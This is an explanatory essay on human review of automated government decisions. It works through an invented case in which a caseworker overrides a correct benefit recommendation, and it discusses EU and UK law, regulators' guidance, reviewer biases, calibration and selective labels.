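# Human review of automated decisions that the caseworker cannot understand

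## How a correct automated decision can be lost in human review

In human review of an automated decision, a person examines a software system's result and has the power to change it. Public agencies now let software make many decisions about people, or largely settle them through a score or recommendation, such as who gets a benefit, how much help a job seeker receives, and which report of child neglect an investigator follows up. The term *automated decision* covers both. The system's *output* is the decision, recommendation, category or score it produces in a single case. The *caseworker* is the official who handles the case, and she *overrides* the output if she replaces it with a different decision. European law calls human review "human intervention" in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and "human oversight" in the AI Act.

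Human review can turn a correct automated decision into a wrong one. A caseworker may overturn the software's correct decision because she cannot see why it is right. The more familiar worry is that she will approve the software's mistakes.

Agencies want both software and reviewers because of an old tension in casework. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how judges, social workers and other front-line officials are expected to treat everyone equally under fixed rules while also responding to each person's circumstances. Agencies adopt algorithms for accuracy, consistency and lower costs, but critics say that many of these algorithms have had high error rates and that a program cannot adapt to circumstances its designers did not foresee. Human review is meant to keep the consistency without the rigidity. Green, who reviewed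 41 policy documents on such oversight, thinks this compromise mostly fails because people are poor at telling good outputs from bad ones.

### What the software does, and when the human looks

Some systems apply rules that people wrote. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a document on human involvement under the GDPR, describes such an algorithm as a relatively simple decision tree (if X, then Y), a formula or a step-by-step plan. A caseworker who has the rules and the file can follow the steps and find the one that went wrong. With machine learning, a computer works out the link between input and output itself, usually from many past cases. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and it may not exist in a form a person could read as a rule. According to the document, meaningful human involvement should be easy enough to organise for rule-based algorithms, but learned ones pose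 a problem of explanation.

Older technology can also do serious harm, though. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts systems without any AI as automated decision-making, and one of its worst examples is Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from 2016 to 2019. The system did little more than compare tax-office income data with what benefit recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice.

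A second difference is how much of the decision is automated. Palmiotto (2024) writes in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that full automation, where the output is the decision, is less common than systems that sort, score or advise while an official decides. Her opening example is a tool that the UK Home Office used on visa applications between 2015 and 2020. It put applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised each application more or less closely according to its level. When two organisations challenged its use, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. This described the procedure accurately but left out how much the allocation can matter. Similarly, according to the EDPS, a process is in effect automated if the official accepts a recommendation mainly because a computer produced it. Agencies still use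 risk scores widely, and Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues note that little is known about what frontline officials do with them.

A caseworker may review the output before it takes effect, which the EDPS regards as the critical window for preventing harm. In other cases, a human reviews the decision only after it has gone out, and only if the person concerned asks. Green has little faith in review on request because it puts the burden on people who have already suffered the decision, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask, and because a remedy can take a long time.

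The timing of the review also affects which correct decisions can be lost. People hardly ever ask for a review when the system has granted their application, so correct grants are fairly safe when review happens only on request, while correct refusals are at risk. When a caseworker must approve each output in advance, both are at risk.

### The rehabilitation allowance

Consider an invented case. A man of 46 has had to give up warehouse work because of a back injury. He applies for a rehabilitation allowance, which pays for treatment and retraining, and for his living costs in the meantime, if the programme gives him a reasonable prospect of working again. The agency uses a machine-learning system trained on earlier applicants. It takes in some two hundred data points about him, among them his age, the length of his past jobs, the spacing of his sick notes, the delay between injury and first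 treatment, and the distance to the nearest clinic. It recommends granting the allowance. The recommendation is right. (The example simply stipulates this; in a real file somebody would have to establish it.)

The caseworker must confirm or change the recommendation before the agency writes to the applicant. She reads the medical report, which is middling, and the employment record, which is patchy, and looks for a single fact that explains the recommendation, but there isn't one. A model of this kind can add up two hundred small contributions, some in his favour and some against, and the size of one may depend on the others. For example, a long gap between two sick notes might count in his favour only because he once held the same job for nine years. Removing any single item would probably not change the recommendation. However long she searches the file, she finds only a weak-looking application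 with a favourable recommendation, and she refuses the allowance.

The caseworker need not be careless for this to happen. She has the time, the authority and the complete file, and she knows of no decisive fact about the man that the system left out. Under a written rule (say, under 55, insured for five years, a doctor's certificate attached), she could have checked each condition and signed. But here she cannot work out how the file leads to the result. A system is *opaque* to a person who cannot follow its reasons for an output.

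### Four results of review

An output is correct or wrong, and the caseworker keeps it or overrides it. That gives four results.

| | Caseworker keeps the output | Caseworker overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | The correct decision stands | Wrongful override |
| **Output wrong** | Missed error | The error is gone |

The two failures are the *wrongful override*, which is what happens to the man with the back injury, and the *missed error*, a wrong output that the caseworker lets stand. Overriding a wrong output always yields the right decision when the only options are to grant or to refuse, but it may not when there are more options. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support, so an adviser who rejected a wrong category could still have picked another wrong one.

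Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. The signal here is a wrong output. A caseworker's *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and her *wrongful-override rate* is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. Neither rate is informative alone, because a caseworker who overrides everything catches every error but also rejects every correct decision, and one who overrides nothing keeps every correct decision but misses every error. A caseworker who can tell wrong outputs from correct ones will override the wrong ones at a higher rate.

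In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe the ideal as a human who steps in when the algorithm makes an erroneous or discriminatory decision and leaves correct and fair decisions alone. In their experiment, they asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university, to predict how other people had done in a maths test, and offered them estimates from a statistical model or from other humans. When participants could adjust the estimates, their adjustments lowered accuracy. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, which is roughly the opposite of the ideal. The students were making numerical guesses, which is a different task from making a yes-or-no decision on somebody's income. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that reviewers will correct the decisions that are wrong.

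Psychologists have named two tendencies similar to the two failures. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output too readily, even against contrary evidence. Green distinguishes doing nothing because the system gave no alert from following the system's advice when the evidence contradicts it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output when one would accept the same or worse advice from a human.

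Automation bias and algorithm aversion are dispositions, and a reviewer can miss an error or wrongly override a correct decision without having either. According to the EDPS, the staff who handled Robodebt notices had in theory both the power and the understanding to override them, but management put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Under those conditions, staff could miss errors without trusting computers too much. Similarly, nothing in the allowance example shows that the caseworker is averse to algorithms. She might also have rejected a note in the file from an experienced colleague that read "grant this" and gave no reasons.

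Writers on oversight have paid more attention to errors that reviewers miss than to correct decisions that reviewers overturn. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) defines its problem as the tendency of the human in the loop to become complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident, all of which lead towards accepting too much. The EDPS writes that when an operator struggles to interpret or trust an opaque system, the result can be overreliance or hesitation to override a flawed recommendation, and both leave a wrong output standing. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of oversight, does mention that people also under-rely on AI, and that a reviewer can introduce an error into an output that was accurate or fair.

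Green's work is the most relevant to the worry about the allowance. He reads the experiments as showing that people discount accurate recommendations, rely on inaccurate ones, and typically make matters worse when they override an algorithm. He attributes this to their difficulty in judging how accurate a prediction is. The caseworker's problem is similar but not the same, because a person can know that a system is right nineteen times out of twenty without knowing how it reaches its decisions, or follow every step of a calculation without knowing how often it is right.

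### The worry as an argument

Written out for the allowance case, the worry has five premises.

1. The output is correct.
2. The caseworker cannot follow its basis.
3. For that reason she overrides it.
4. The person concerned gets a worse decision than the output would have given him.
5. Human review exists to prevent worse decisions.

*Conclusion:* human review here defeats its own purpose.

Observation could settle some of these claims, but others depend on what a word means or what an institution is for. Premises 1 and 2 involve both kinds of question. Whether a system's outputs are correct is an empirical question once somebody has fixed a standard of correctness, but choosing that standard is conceptual work. It could be the terms of the statute, what later happens to the applicant, or the verdict of a panel of experts. Whether this caseworker can follow this output is also an empirical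 question, but "follow" might mean seeing which data counted, being able to redo the calculation, or being able to state a reason that a court would accept. She might be able to do one of these without being able to do the others.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim about causes. A high number of overrides in an agency with an opaque system would not establish it, because caseworkers also override for other reasons, such as suspecting that the data are out of date, fearing blame for an overpayment, or disliking the software. Researchers could test the premise directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same correct outputs, letting only one group understand the basis for them, and comparing how often each group overrides. Not understanding a system could also make caseworkers override it less. The EDPS suggests that operators who feel unqualified to challenge a system working on specialised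 data tend to defer to it, and when the output is correct, deferring keeps the correct decision in place.

Premise 4 follows almost entirely from what comes before it, although it looks empirical. If granting was the correct decision and refusing was the only alternative, then the refusal was worse. This assumes that a decision is good or bad because of its result, so that a correct grant without reasons is better than an incorrect refusal with them. "Worse" must also mean worse by the standard of correctness, which may differ from worse for the applicant. If a caseworker overrides a correct refusal and grants an allowance, the decision is worse in this sense, though the applicant is probably happy with it.

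Premise 5 is about the purpose of human oversight, so counting cases could not confirm it, but it has respectable support. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) bases its account of effective oversight on the claim that the main objective is to mitigate risk, and the EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. Legislators may also have had other purposes in mind, such as dignity or accountability, and how far the argument can rely on the premise depends on the law's purpose.

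The word "here" limits the conclusion to one caseworker and one file. A defender of human review could readily accept it, since any safeguard will sometimes fail. Anyone using it to object to review as a practice would need to know how often correct outputs are lost this way, how many wrong ones the same caseworkers catch, and how often the system errs.

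## What human review is meant to protect

Premise 5 of the argument was that human review exists to prevent worse decisions. If that is its only purpose, the caseworker who refused the rehabilitation allowance used the safeguard to harm the man it was meant to protect. But review might also exist to let him make his case, or to ensure that an official is accountable for the result, and it could still serve those purposes despite her mistake. Legislators have seldom stated plainly which purpose they intended, so this section starts with what they require a reviewer to do.

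### The reviewer in European and British law

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In practice, this works as a ban with three exceptions. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists these as necessity for a contract, permission by law and explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

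A public agency can seldom rely on contract or consent. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, made this point about the national tax office in its August 2025 letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, and it counts a right to human intervention among the safeguards that a law can provide. A human can therefore intervene before or after a decision takes effect. If she takes a real part beforehand, the decision is no longer solely automated and falls outside the ban on such decisions. Intervention afterwards is a remedy for a solely automated decision. The authority applies the same standard of meaningful intervention to both.

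The ban also covers favourable decisions. In its earlier advice to the Dutch government, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens drew this conclusion from Amsterdam appeal court rulings about drivers for the ride-hailing firms Ola and Uber. It is enough that a type of decision can affect people significantly, whatever its effect on a particular person. So an agency without a suitable law cannot let its software grant allowances without review on the ground that nobody complains about a grant.

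Dutch law has an exception for public bodies, but it does not cover profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's health or behaviour. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, software is profiling if it picks out claims above a certain amount because large claims tend to be risky. If it picks them out because a statute sets a different rate for them, it is only applying the law to a fact. The allowance system profiles a man when it estimates his chance of working again from his sick notes and job history, whereas a written rule about age and years of insurance would not profile him. The requirement for a human reviewer therefore applies mainly to the kind of system whose results caseworkers find hardest to follow.

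Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an official routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

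The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank used this score when it refused the person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision, much as the Home Office argued about its visa tool. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human takes the final decision, according to a paper of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

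If caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation, a court may conclude that the software decides. This gives agencies an incentive to seek overrides, even though careful reviewers of a very good system would also accept nearly every recommendation. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 50. A reviewer who overrides 50 at random has the same override rate, but on average she corrects only two or three errors and reverses 47 or 48 correct decisions. An agency that uses the override rate to show that its staff really decide could be satisfied with either reviewer.

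Article 14 of the AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Their makers must design them so that a human can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust the system too much), and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output. The duties about understanding and interpretation should help against both automation bias and algorithm aversion, but Article 14 names only the first, and it sets no test for when to override the output.

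Article 14(2) also comes closest to stating the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may arise from using the system. This supports premise 5 only in part, because those risks come from the system, while the man with the back injury was harmed by the person who was supposed to guard against them.

Agencies do not yet have to comply with these duties. Legislators originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reported a provisional agreement of 7 May on a package of amendments. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for high-risk uses such as benefit decisions now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

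A companion proposal would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Parliament's tracking page, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, dates it to 19 November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments seem to have had doubts too. The Council of the EU circulated a compromise draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, in February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the Article 22 change from the draft that emerged around then. By June, Truth on the Market wrote that the AI and GDPR proposals had "diverged sharply", with an agreement only on AI. There is no sign that legislators have adopted the change, so the present Article 22 still governs the caseworker's work.

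The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", so the test leaves open much the same questions as the European guidelines.

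The larger difference is that British organisations may now take most significant decisions by software alone, if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Reviews then tend to happen on request, which makes correct grants safer than under the European rule. But decisions that use health data are still more tightly restricted. Sick notes are health data, so the man's application would probably still need either human involvement or a specific legal basis.

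### Two regulators on unreliable reviewers

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes both automation bias and algorithm aversion, in which reviewers reject good outputs. The authority associates algorithm aversion especially with decisions about people, such as those on visas and loans. It concludes that adding a human does not always improve the result.

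The draft's advice still leans towards catching errors. For example, it suggests that an agency test reviewers by planting misleading outputs among the real ones and seeing whether they object. The authority does not suggest also planting correct outputs that look odd, to see whether reviewers leave them alone, although its suggestion of giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy could reveal both kinds of mistake. The final version followed in July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises it as requiring interfaces that prevent automation bias and monitoring that includes override rates. The summary does not mention algorithm aversion, but it is short, so the full document may still discuss it.

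The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is fairly strict on competence. In its 2024 advice, it says an official must know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. In its letter to the tax office a year later, it asks for an understanding at least in outline. This matters because, according to the consultation draft, a reviewer who has to weigh an algorithm's result without insight into the algorithm must in effect reassess the whole case. This happened with the allowance. The caseworker may well have known in outline how the system worked, but that did not help her with this applicant, so she made up her own mind from the file.

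The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the tax office that human intervention is meaningful when a person's assessment, rather than the computer, determines the consequences. It added that an unclear system can hinder an employee so much that the decision still counts as solely automated. The tax office had reported human intervention for more than three quarters of its hundred-plus selection tools, and the authority asked it to check whether that intervention was meaningful. If a caseworker signs a correct recommendation to grant an allowance without being able to follow it, a critic can call her signature a token gesture. If she wrongly refuses the allowance on her own reading of the file, it is clear that a human decided. An anxious agency or caseworker might therefore find the wrongful refusal easier to defend than the correct grant. This is an inference from the standard, and the competence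 requirement counts against it, since a reviewer who does not understand the system is not obviously qualified to overrule it either.

In its September 2025 briefing, the EDPS lists assumptions about human reviewers that it considers flawed. One is that automation does not affect human judgement. The briefing cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Another is that the people nominally in charge have real authority. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

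The EDPS points out that an operator with formal authority to override a system may also hesitate to do so, for fear of being blamed if the system later proves right. This fear counteracts the incentive to look independent, and which of the two is stronger will depend on whom an agency punishes.

The assumption closest to premise 5 is that a human and a machine together decide better than either alone. The EDPS calls this misleading and quotes Rebecca Crootof and colleagues' warning that a hybrid can produce "the worst of both worlds", for instance when human bias undermines the algorithm's consistency. The premise could still be true, because a safeguard can be meant to improve decisions and fail to do so. But the evidence makes it harder to believe that a legislator who knew it would have wanted review only to improve decisions. The briefing can't settle what the law is for, since the EDPS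 expressly offers no legal interpretation in it.

### What survives a wrongful override

Premise 5 relies on the purpose of correcting errors, and a wrongful override defeats that purpose. The system had made no error about the allowance, and the caseworker introduced one.

Official descriptions of the purpose of human review are often vaguer than "correcting errors". According to the press release on the final Dutch guidance, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), human intervention is meant to ensure that decisions are made carefully and to prevent exclusion or discrimination resulting from an algorithm's output. The caseworker read the whole file and took her time, so her refusal might count as careful in this sense even if it was wrong.

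Review can also *attend to individual circumstances*. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), the computer scientist Reuben Binns calls this individual justice, the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits and not only by generalising from other cases. An algorithm works from patterns among many people, and a human can notice what is particular about one of them. The Dutch consultation draft, which refers to Binns, gives the examples of an address field left empty because the person lives at a protected address and a warehouse worker who clocks in late because he has been to the dentist.

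Individual justice seems different from accuracy. A caseworker could meet the man, ask about his back and his plans, form a considered view of him and still wrongly override the system because she misjudged his prospects. He would nevertheless have received individual attention. In this case, the caseworker found no special fact about him and concluded from a weak-looking file that such applicants do not get back to work. That is also a generalisation, based on less data than the system used. Her override therefore denied him individual justice as well, because of how she reached it and not because it was wrong.

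The philosopher of law Frederick Schauer has pressed an old objection, that nobody can judge a person without generalising. He argues that even a doctor who examines a patient's back relies on what she has learned from other patients. If he is right, attending to individual circumstances mostly means using more of the relevant facts, and this purpose becomes hard to separate from the first. The two probably still differ somewhat, because the applicant may know facts that no data set contains, and somebody has to ask him for them.

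*Being heard and being able to contest the decision* are rights of the person concerned. Article 22(3) lists them separately from human intervention, which suggests that a reviewer's silent reading of the file was never supposed to replace them. After the wrongful override, the man can still object to the refusal under ordinary administrative law, but the software would have granted him the allowance, so without the override he would have had nothing to object to. If the caseworker's involvement was meaningful, her refusal was not a solely automated decision, and the safeguards of Article 22 no longer apply to it.

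A duty to hear him before refusing would have changed more. He might have explained the long gap between the sick notes, or said he had already found a retraining place. She would then have been less likely to override. If she had refused anyway, the review would have served this purpose but failed at the first.

*Keeping someone answerable* comes out differently again, because here the override may even help. Had the caseworker signed the recommendation, she could have told an angry taxpayer or an auditor little beyond the fact that the system advised it. Having refused, she can name the medical report and the employment record, and a supervisor or a court can tell her that she weighed them badly. Her reasons are poor but they are hers. (Whether missing reasons can justify setting aside a correct decision is a separate matter.)

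But answerability of this kind is easy to abuse. The EDPS warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The Dutch draft keeps final responsibility with the organisation, and mentions the concern that reviewers are blamed for harm caused by the choice to deploy the system or by bad design. An agency that gives its staff a system they cannot follow, and then blames one of them for overriding it, has not answered for its own choice to use that system.

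The last and least definite purpose is *respect for dignity*. The worry is that an official process reduces a person to data when a machine settles something important about his life. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that human discretion may protect dignity, but it lists many candidates for what discretion consists of (empathy, conscience, creativity, experience) and concedes that the answer is unclear. If dignity only requires that a human decides, the wrongful override respects it. This seems too low a standard, since the caseworker never met the man and turned him down because he looked weak on paper. A fuller idea of dignity would require her to take his interests seriously, and then it matters a good deal that she refused him money he was entitled to only because she could not make sense of a favourable result.

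Premise 5 therefore needs a weaker form: human review exists partly to prevent worse decisions. It follows that the caseworker defeated one important purpose of review. Whether she defeated review as a whole depends on how much its other purposes matter.

### Whether anyone needs a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examines possible grounds for such a right against the state, including accuracy, participation, reasons, individual treatment and the wider effects of algorithms on social power. He finds that none of them justifies a general right. Human decision-makers also make mistakes and generalise, and their actual reasoning is often hidden from the people they judge and even from themselves. Where an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, Huq thinks other remedies suit the problem better than handing the case to a person. He tentatively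 prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would have to meet standards of due process, privacy and equality as well as produce accurate probabilities.

If Huq is right, the worry about the allowance becomes much stronger, because the man was entitled to the output of a properly tested system and the caseworker deprived him of it in the name of a right that did not help him. But it is hard to find out whether a system is good enough for applicants to be entitled to its output. A real applicant can't test a model on thousands of other people's files, and in the Robodebt case a government ran a bad system for a long time while treating it as a good one. A right to a well-calibrated decision therefore requires an institution with the data and the power to check calibration. Until there is one, a human reviewer with a file may be the only check an applicant has.

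The philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) defends human decisions more directly. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, he argues that the debate about replacing judges with AI has concentrated too much on whether the results conform to the law. He thinks the process matters too, including whether someone can explain the decision and answer for it, and whether there is reciprocity between the person who judges and the person judged. His argument concerns courts and is weaker for a benefits office that sends form letters, but an official who decides on someone's income also exercises power over that person. On this view, a machine's greater accuracy isn't enough to justify replacing the official, since accuracy is only part of what people want from a decision-maker.

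In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi challenge the comparison between human and algorithmic decisions. They argue that showing that people decide badly is not enough to justify using algorithms instead, because decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and because algorithms favour what can be counted. They also doubt that humans and algorithms combine easily. That doubt is a reason not to hand decisions over to software and trust a reviewer to correct them, but it is equally a reason to expect reviewers to spoil some of the decisions that the software gets right.

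The disagreement is partly about how much accuracy to give up for a better process, and neither side specifies an amount. The rehabilitation allowance case may not require one. The caseworker did not hear the applicant or learn anything about him that the system had missed, and whatever answerability she added came with a wrong refusal. Even someone who sides with Tasioulas against Huq could say that the man got very little in return for the allowance he lost. The case would be harder to judge if the caseworker had heard him out, given him honest reasons and still refused.

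## What makes an automated decision correct

Premise 1 holds for the rehabilitation allowance only because we stipulated it. To count its wrongful overrides, an agency would first have to decide what makes an output correct, and people mean at least four different things by "correct".

### Four meanings of "correct"

A decision is *legally correct* if the law requires it given the true facts. The man with the back injury is entitled to the allowance if the programme gives him a reasonable prospect of working again, whatever the agency's database contains. A decision is *correctly calculated* if the software processed its data as its makers intended. If a clerk entered the man's nine-year job as nine months, the software might recommend refusal. An engineer who checked every step would find no fault in the calculation, but the law would still require the agency to grant the allowance.

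People also call a recommendation correct if the *prediction comes true*. Suppose the agency grants the allowance, the man retrains as a dispatcher, and a car accident ends his working life a month later. The prediction failed, but the grant was legally correct because the legal test was his prospects on the day of the decision, and those were reasonable.

Finally, an output may seem correct because it comes from a system that is *right more often than officials*. If the system gets 90 files in 100 right and officials get 80, the system's ten wrong outputs also come from the more accurate source. The comparison gives a caseworker some reason to trust a recommendation that she can't check, but it doesn't show that this particular recommendation was correct. It also relies on one of the other meanings of "correct", since somebody must have decided what counted as right before measuring accuracy.

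The worry about the allowance is about legal correctness, because a public agency owes the man what the law gives him. The other three are at best evidence of legal correctness, and how good that evidence is depends on the kind of rule. *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making* (Weitzenboeck, 2021) reports that the Norwegian agency treats the medical requirement for sickness benefit as met if the claim comes with a medical certificate that gives a valid diagnosis. It quotes the legal scholar Schartum, who says full automation requires that every relevant fact exist as machine-readable data and that the program contain a correct and complete version of the legal rules. When both hold, a correctly calculated decision is also legally correct. Records often fall short of this, so the documents behind several of the Norwegian laws say that staff must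 be able to correct a decision by hand if the data were wrong.

Words like "reasonable" and "likely" are much harder to turn into code. In late 2021, nine Norwegian statutes and regulations allowed full automation of discretionary terms only where the decision was "indubitable", meaning roughly that a human assessor would have no doubt about it. Weitzenboeck complains that the legislators never explained how to tell whether a decision meets this standard. A decision about whether someone has a "reasonable prospect of working again" would hardly qualify, since two careful officials could read the man's file and disagree. The law might even allow both answers, in which case neither a grant nor a refusal would be legally incorrect.

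### Forecasts and thresholds

The recommendation is probably based on a number, such as a 70 per cent chance that the man will work again if he gets the programme. Whether or not he works again, the result won't show that 70 per cent was the right figure for him.

Forecasts of this kind have to be judged over many cases. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the basic idea of *calibration*: of 100 events with a forecast of 60 per cent, about 60 should occur, and of 100 with a forecast of 90 per cent, about 90. More exactly, let $p_i$ be the forecast for person $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecasts for a group of $d$ people are calibrated if

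$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i,$$

that is, if the forecasts add up to the number of events. As Höltgen puts it, calibration tells you how many events will occur without telling you which ones. That is enough for an agency that is planning next year's budget, but an applicant cares about one case.

Calibration is also a weak test. If 60 per cent of all applicants return to work, a program that prints "60 per cent" for every one of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. An evaluator can make the test stricter by checking calibration within smaller groups, but she has to choose the groups. Perhaps half of the men over 45 with back injuries return to work, and four fifths of the people who once held a job for nine years. The man belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *Does calibration mean what they say it means*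 (2024) points out that, unless prediction is perfect, everyone belongs to some groups in which the scores are calibrated and to others in which they are not. Doctors have the same problem, because valid methods can produce very different risk estimates for the same patient, according to Stern (2010) in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*.

So two equally accurate systems might put the man's chance of returning to work at 70 and at 40 per cent, and the "correct" output for him would depend on which one the agency had bought. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that such disagreement cannot remain widespread if enough data are available. If one model gives a group of people a much higher chance than the other does, at least one model must be wrong about that group. An analyst can find the error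 by counting how many of them do return to work, then correct the model and compare the two again. After a limited number of rounds, the models agree about almost everybody.

This guarantees agreement but not truth. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain with one in which God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time. No one could ever use weather records to tell the two apart. The models may also still disagree about a few people, and Roth and colleagues suggest giving those people extra human attention or the benefit of the doubt. If the man were one of them, it would be harder to call the caseworker's doubts about his 70 per cent a mistake.

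A forecast becomes a decision only when somebody sets a threshold. If the agency grants the allowance from 50 per cent upwards, the man gets it, and if it grants from 75 per cent, he doesn't, although the forecast is the same. Where the threshold should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $W$ be the harm of paying for a programme that fails and $L$ the harm of refusing someone whom it would have helped. With a chance of success $p$, granting does less harm on average if $pL > (1-p)W$, which is the same as

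$$p > \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

The threshold is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad, and one third if refusing the wrong person is twice as bad. Data about applicants cannot determine $W$ and $L$, because they are policy choices. A caseworker might accept the 70 per cent figure and still refuse the application because she thinks public money should go only to safer prospects. She would be disagreeing with the policy, so a more accurate model would not resolve the disagreement.

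The number of wrongful overrides also depends on what "correct" means. If 100 applicants each have a well-calibrated forecast of a 70 per cent chance of working again, and the threshold grants all of them the allowance, about 70 will work again and 30 won't. A caseworker who refuses ten of them on a hunch that is no better than chance will, on average, refuse seven people who would have worked again and three who wouldn't. Seven of her overrides are wrongful if "correct" means that the prediction comes true. All ten are wrongful if the law counts a 70 per cent chance as a reasonable prospect, because every applicant she refused was then entitled to the allowance.

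### Outcomes that nobody observes

To count the seven, the agency would have to know how the refused applicants would have done in the programme. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which records show outcomes only for people who received a particular decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the problem in child protection, where the outcome of a hotline report may become visible only if a human decides that the report merits a follow-up.

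Payroll records might show that a refused applicant is working a year later, but this doesn't settle whether the refusal was right. If he found work without the programme, he might have found better work with it, or he might never have needed it. The programme might also have failed to help an applicant who found none. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tasks in which the decision can change the outcome from those in which it can't. The allowance is meant to change the outcome, so a full check would compare what happened to the applicant with what would have happened under the opposite decision, but nobody can observe both.

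If a caseworker overrides a refusal and grants the allowance, the agency can later see whether the person went back to work, but it gets no comparable evidence if she overrides a grant. A manager who learns from visible failures will therefore hear much more about reviewers who were too generous than about those who were too strict, and may well tell everyone to be stricter.

The same gap can affect the system itself. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains what a model learns if it trains only on observed outcomes. The model's makers may want the probability of success given a person's data, $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, but they get $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the probability for people with those data whom an official had already selected. Suppose earlier caseworkers met their applicants and approved those with patchy employment records only if they seemed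 unusually determined. The records would show people with patchy histories doing rather well, and the system would overestimate the chances of a man with a similar history whose determination nobody has assessed. A caseworker who distrusts a favourable recommendation on a weak-looking file could therefore be right, even if she could not explain why.

Researchers can get round part of the problem with a method, listed by Guerdan and colleagues, that uses differences in how lenient officials are. If files reach officials more or less at random, the lenient officials' cases show what happens to the sort of people whom stricter colleagues turn away. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed quasi-experimental tools to judge overrides in bail cases despite the missing outcomes. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the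 algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. They also found that the other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These findings describe how well each judge's overrides turn out overall and don't identify the individual defendants about whom the algorithm was right and the judge was wrong.

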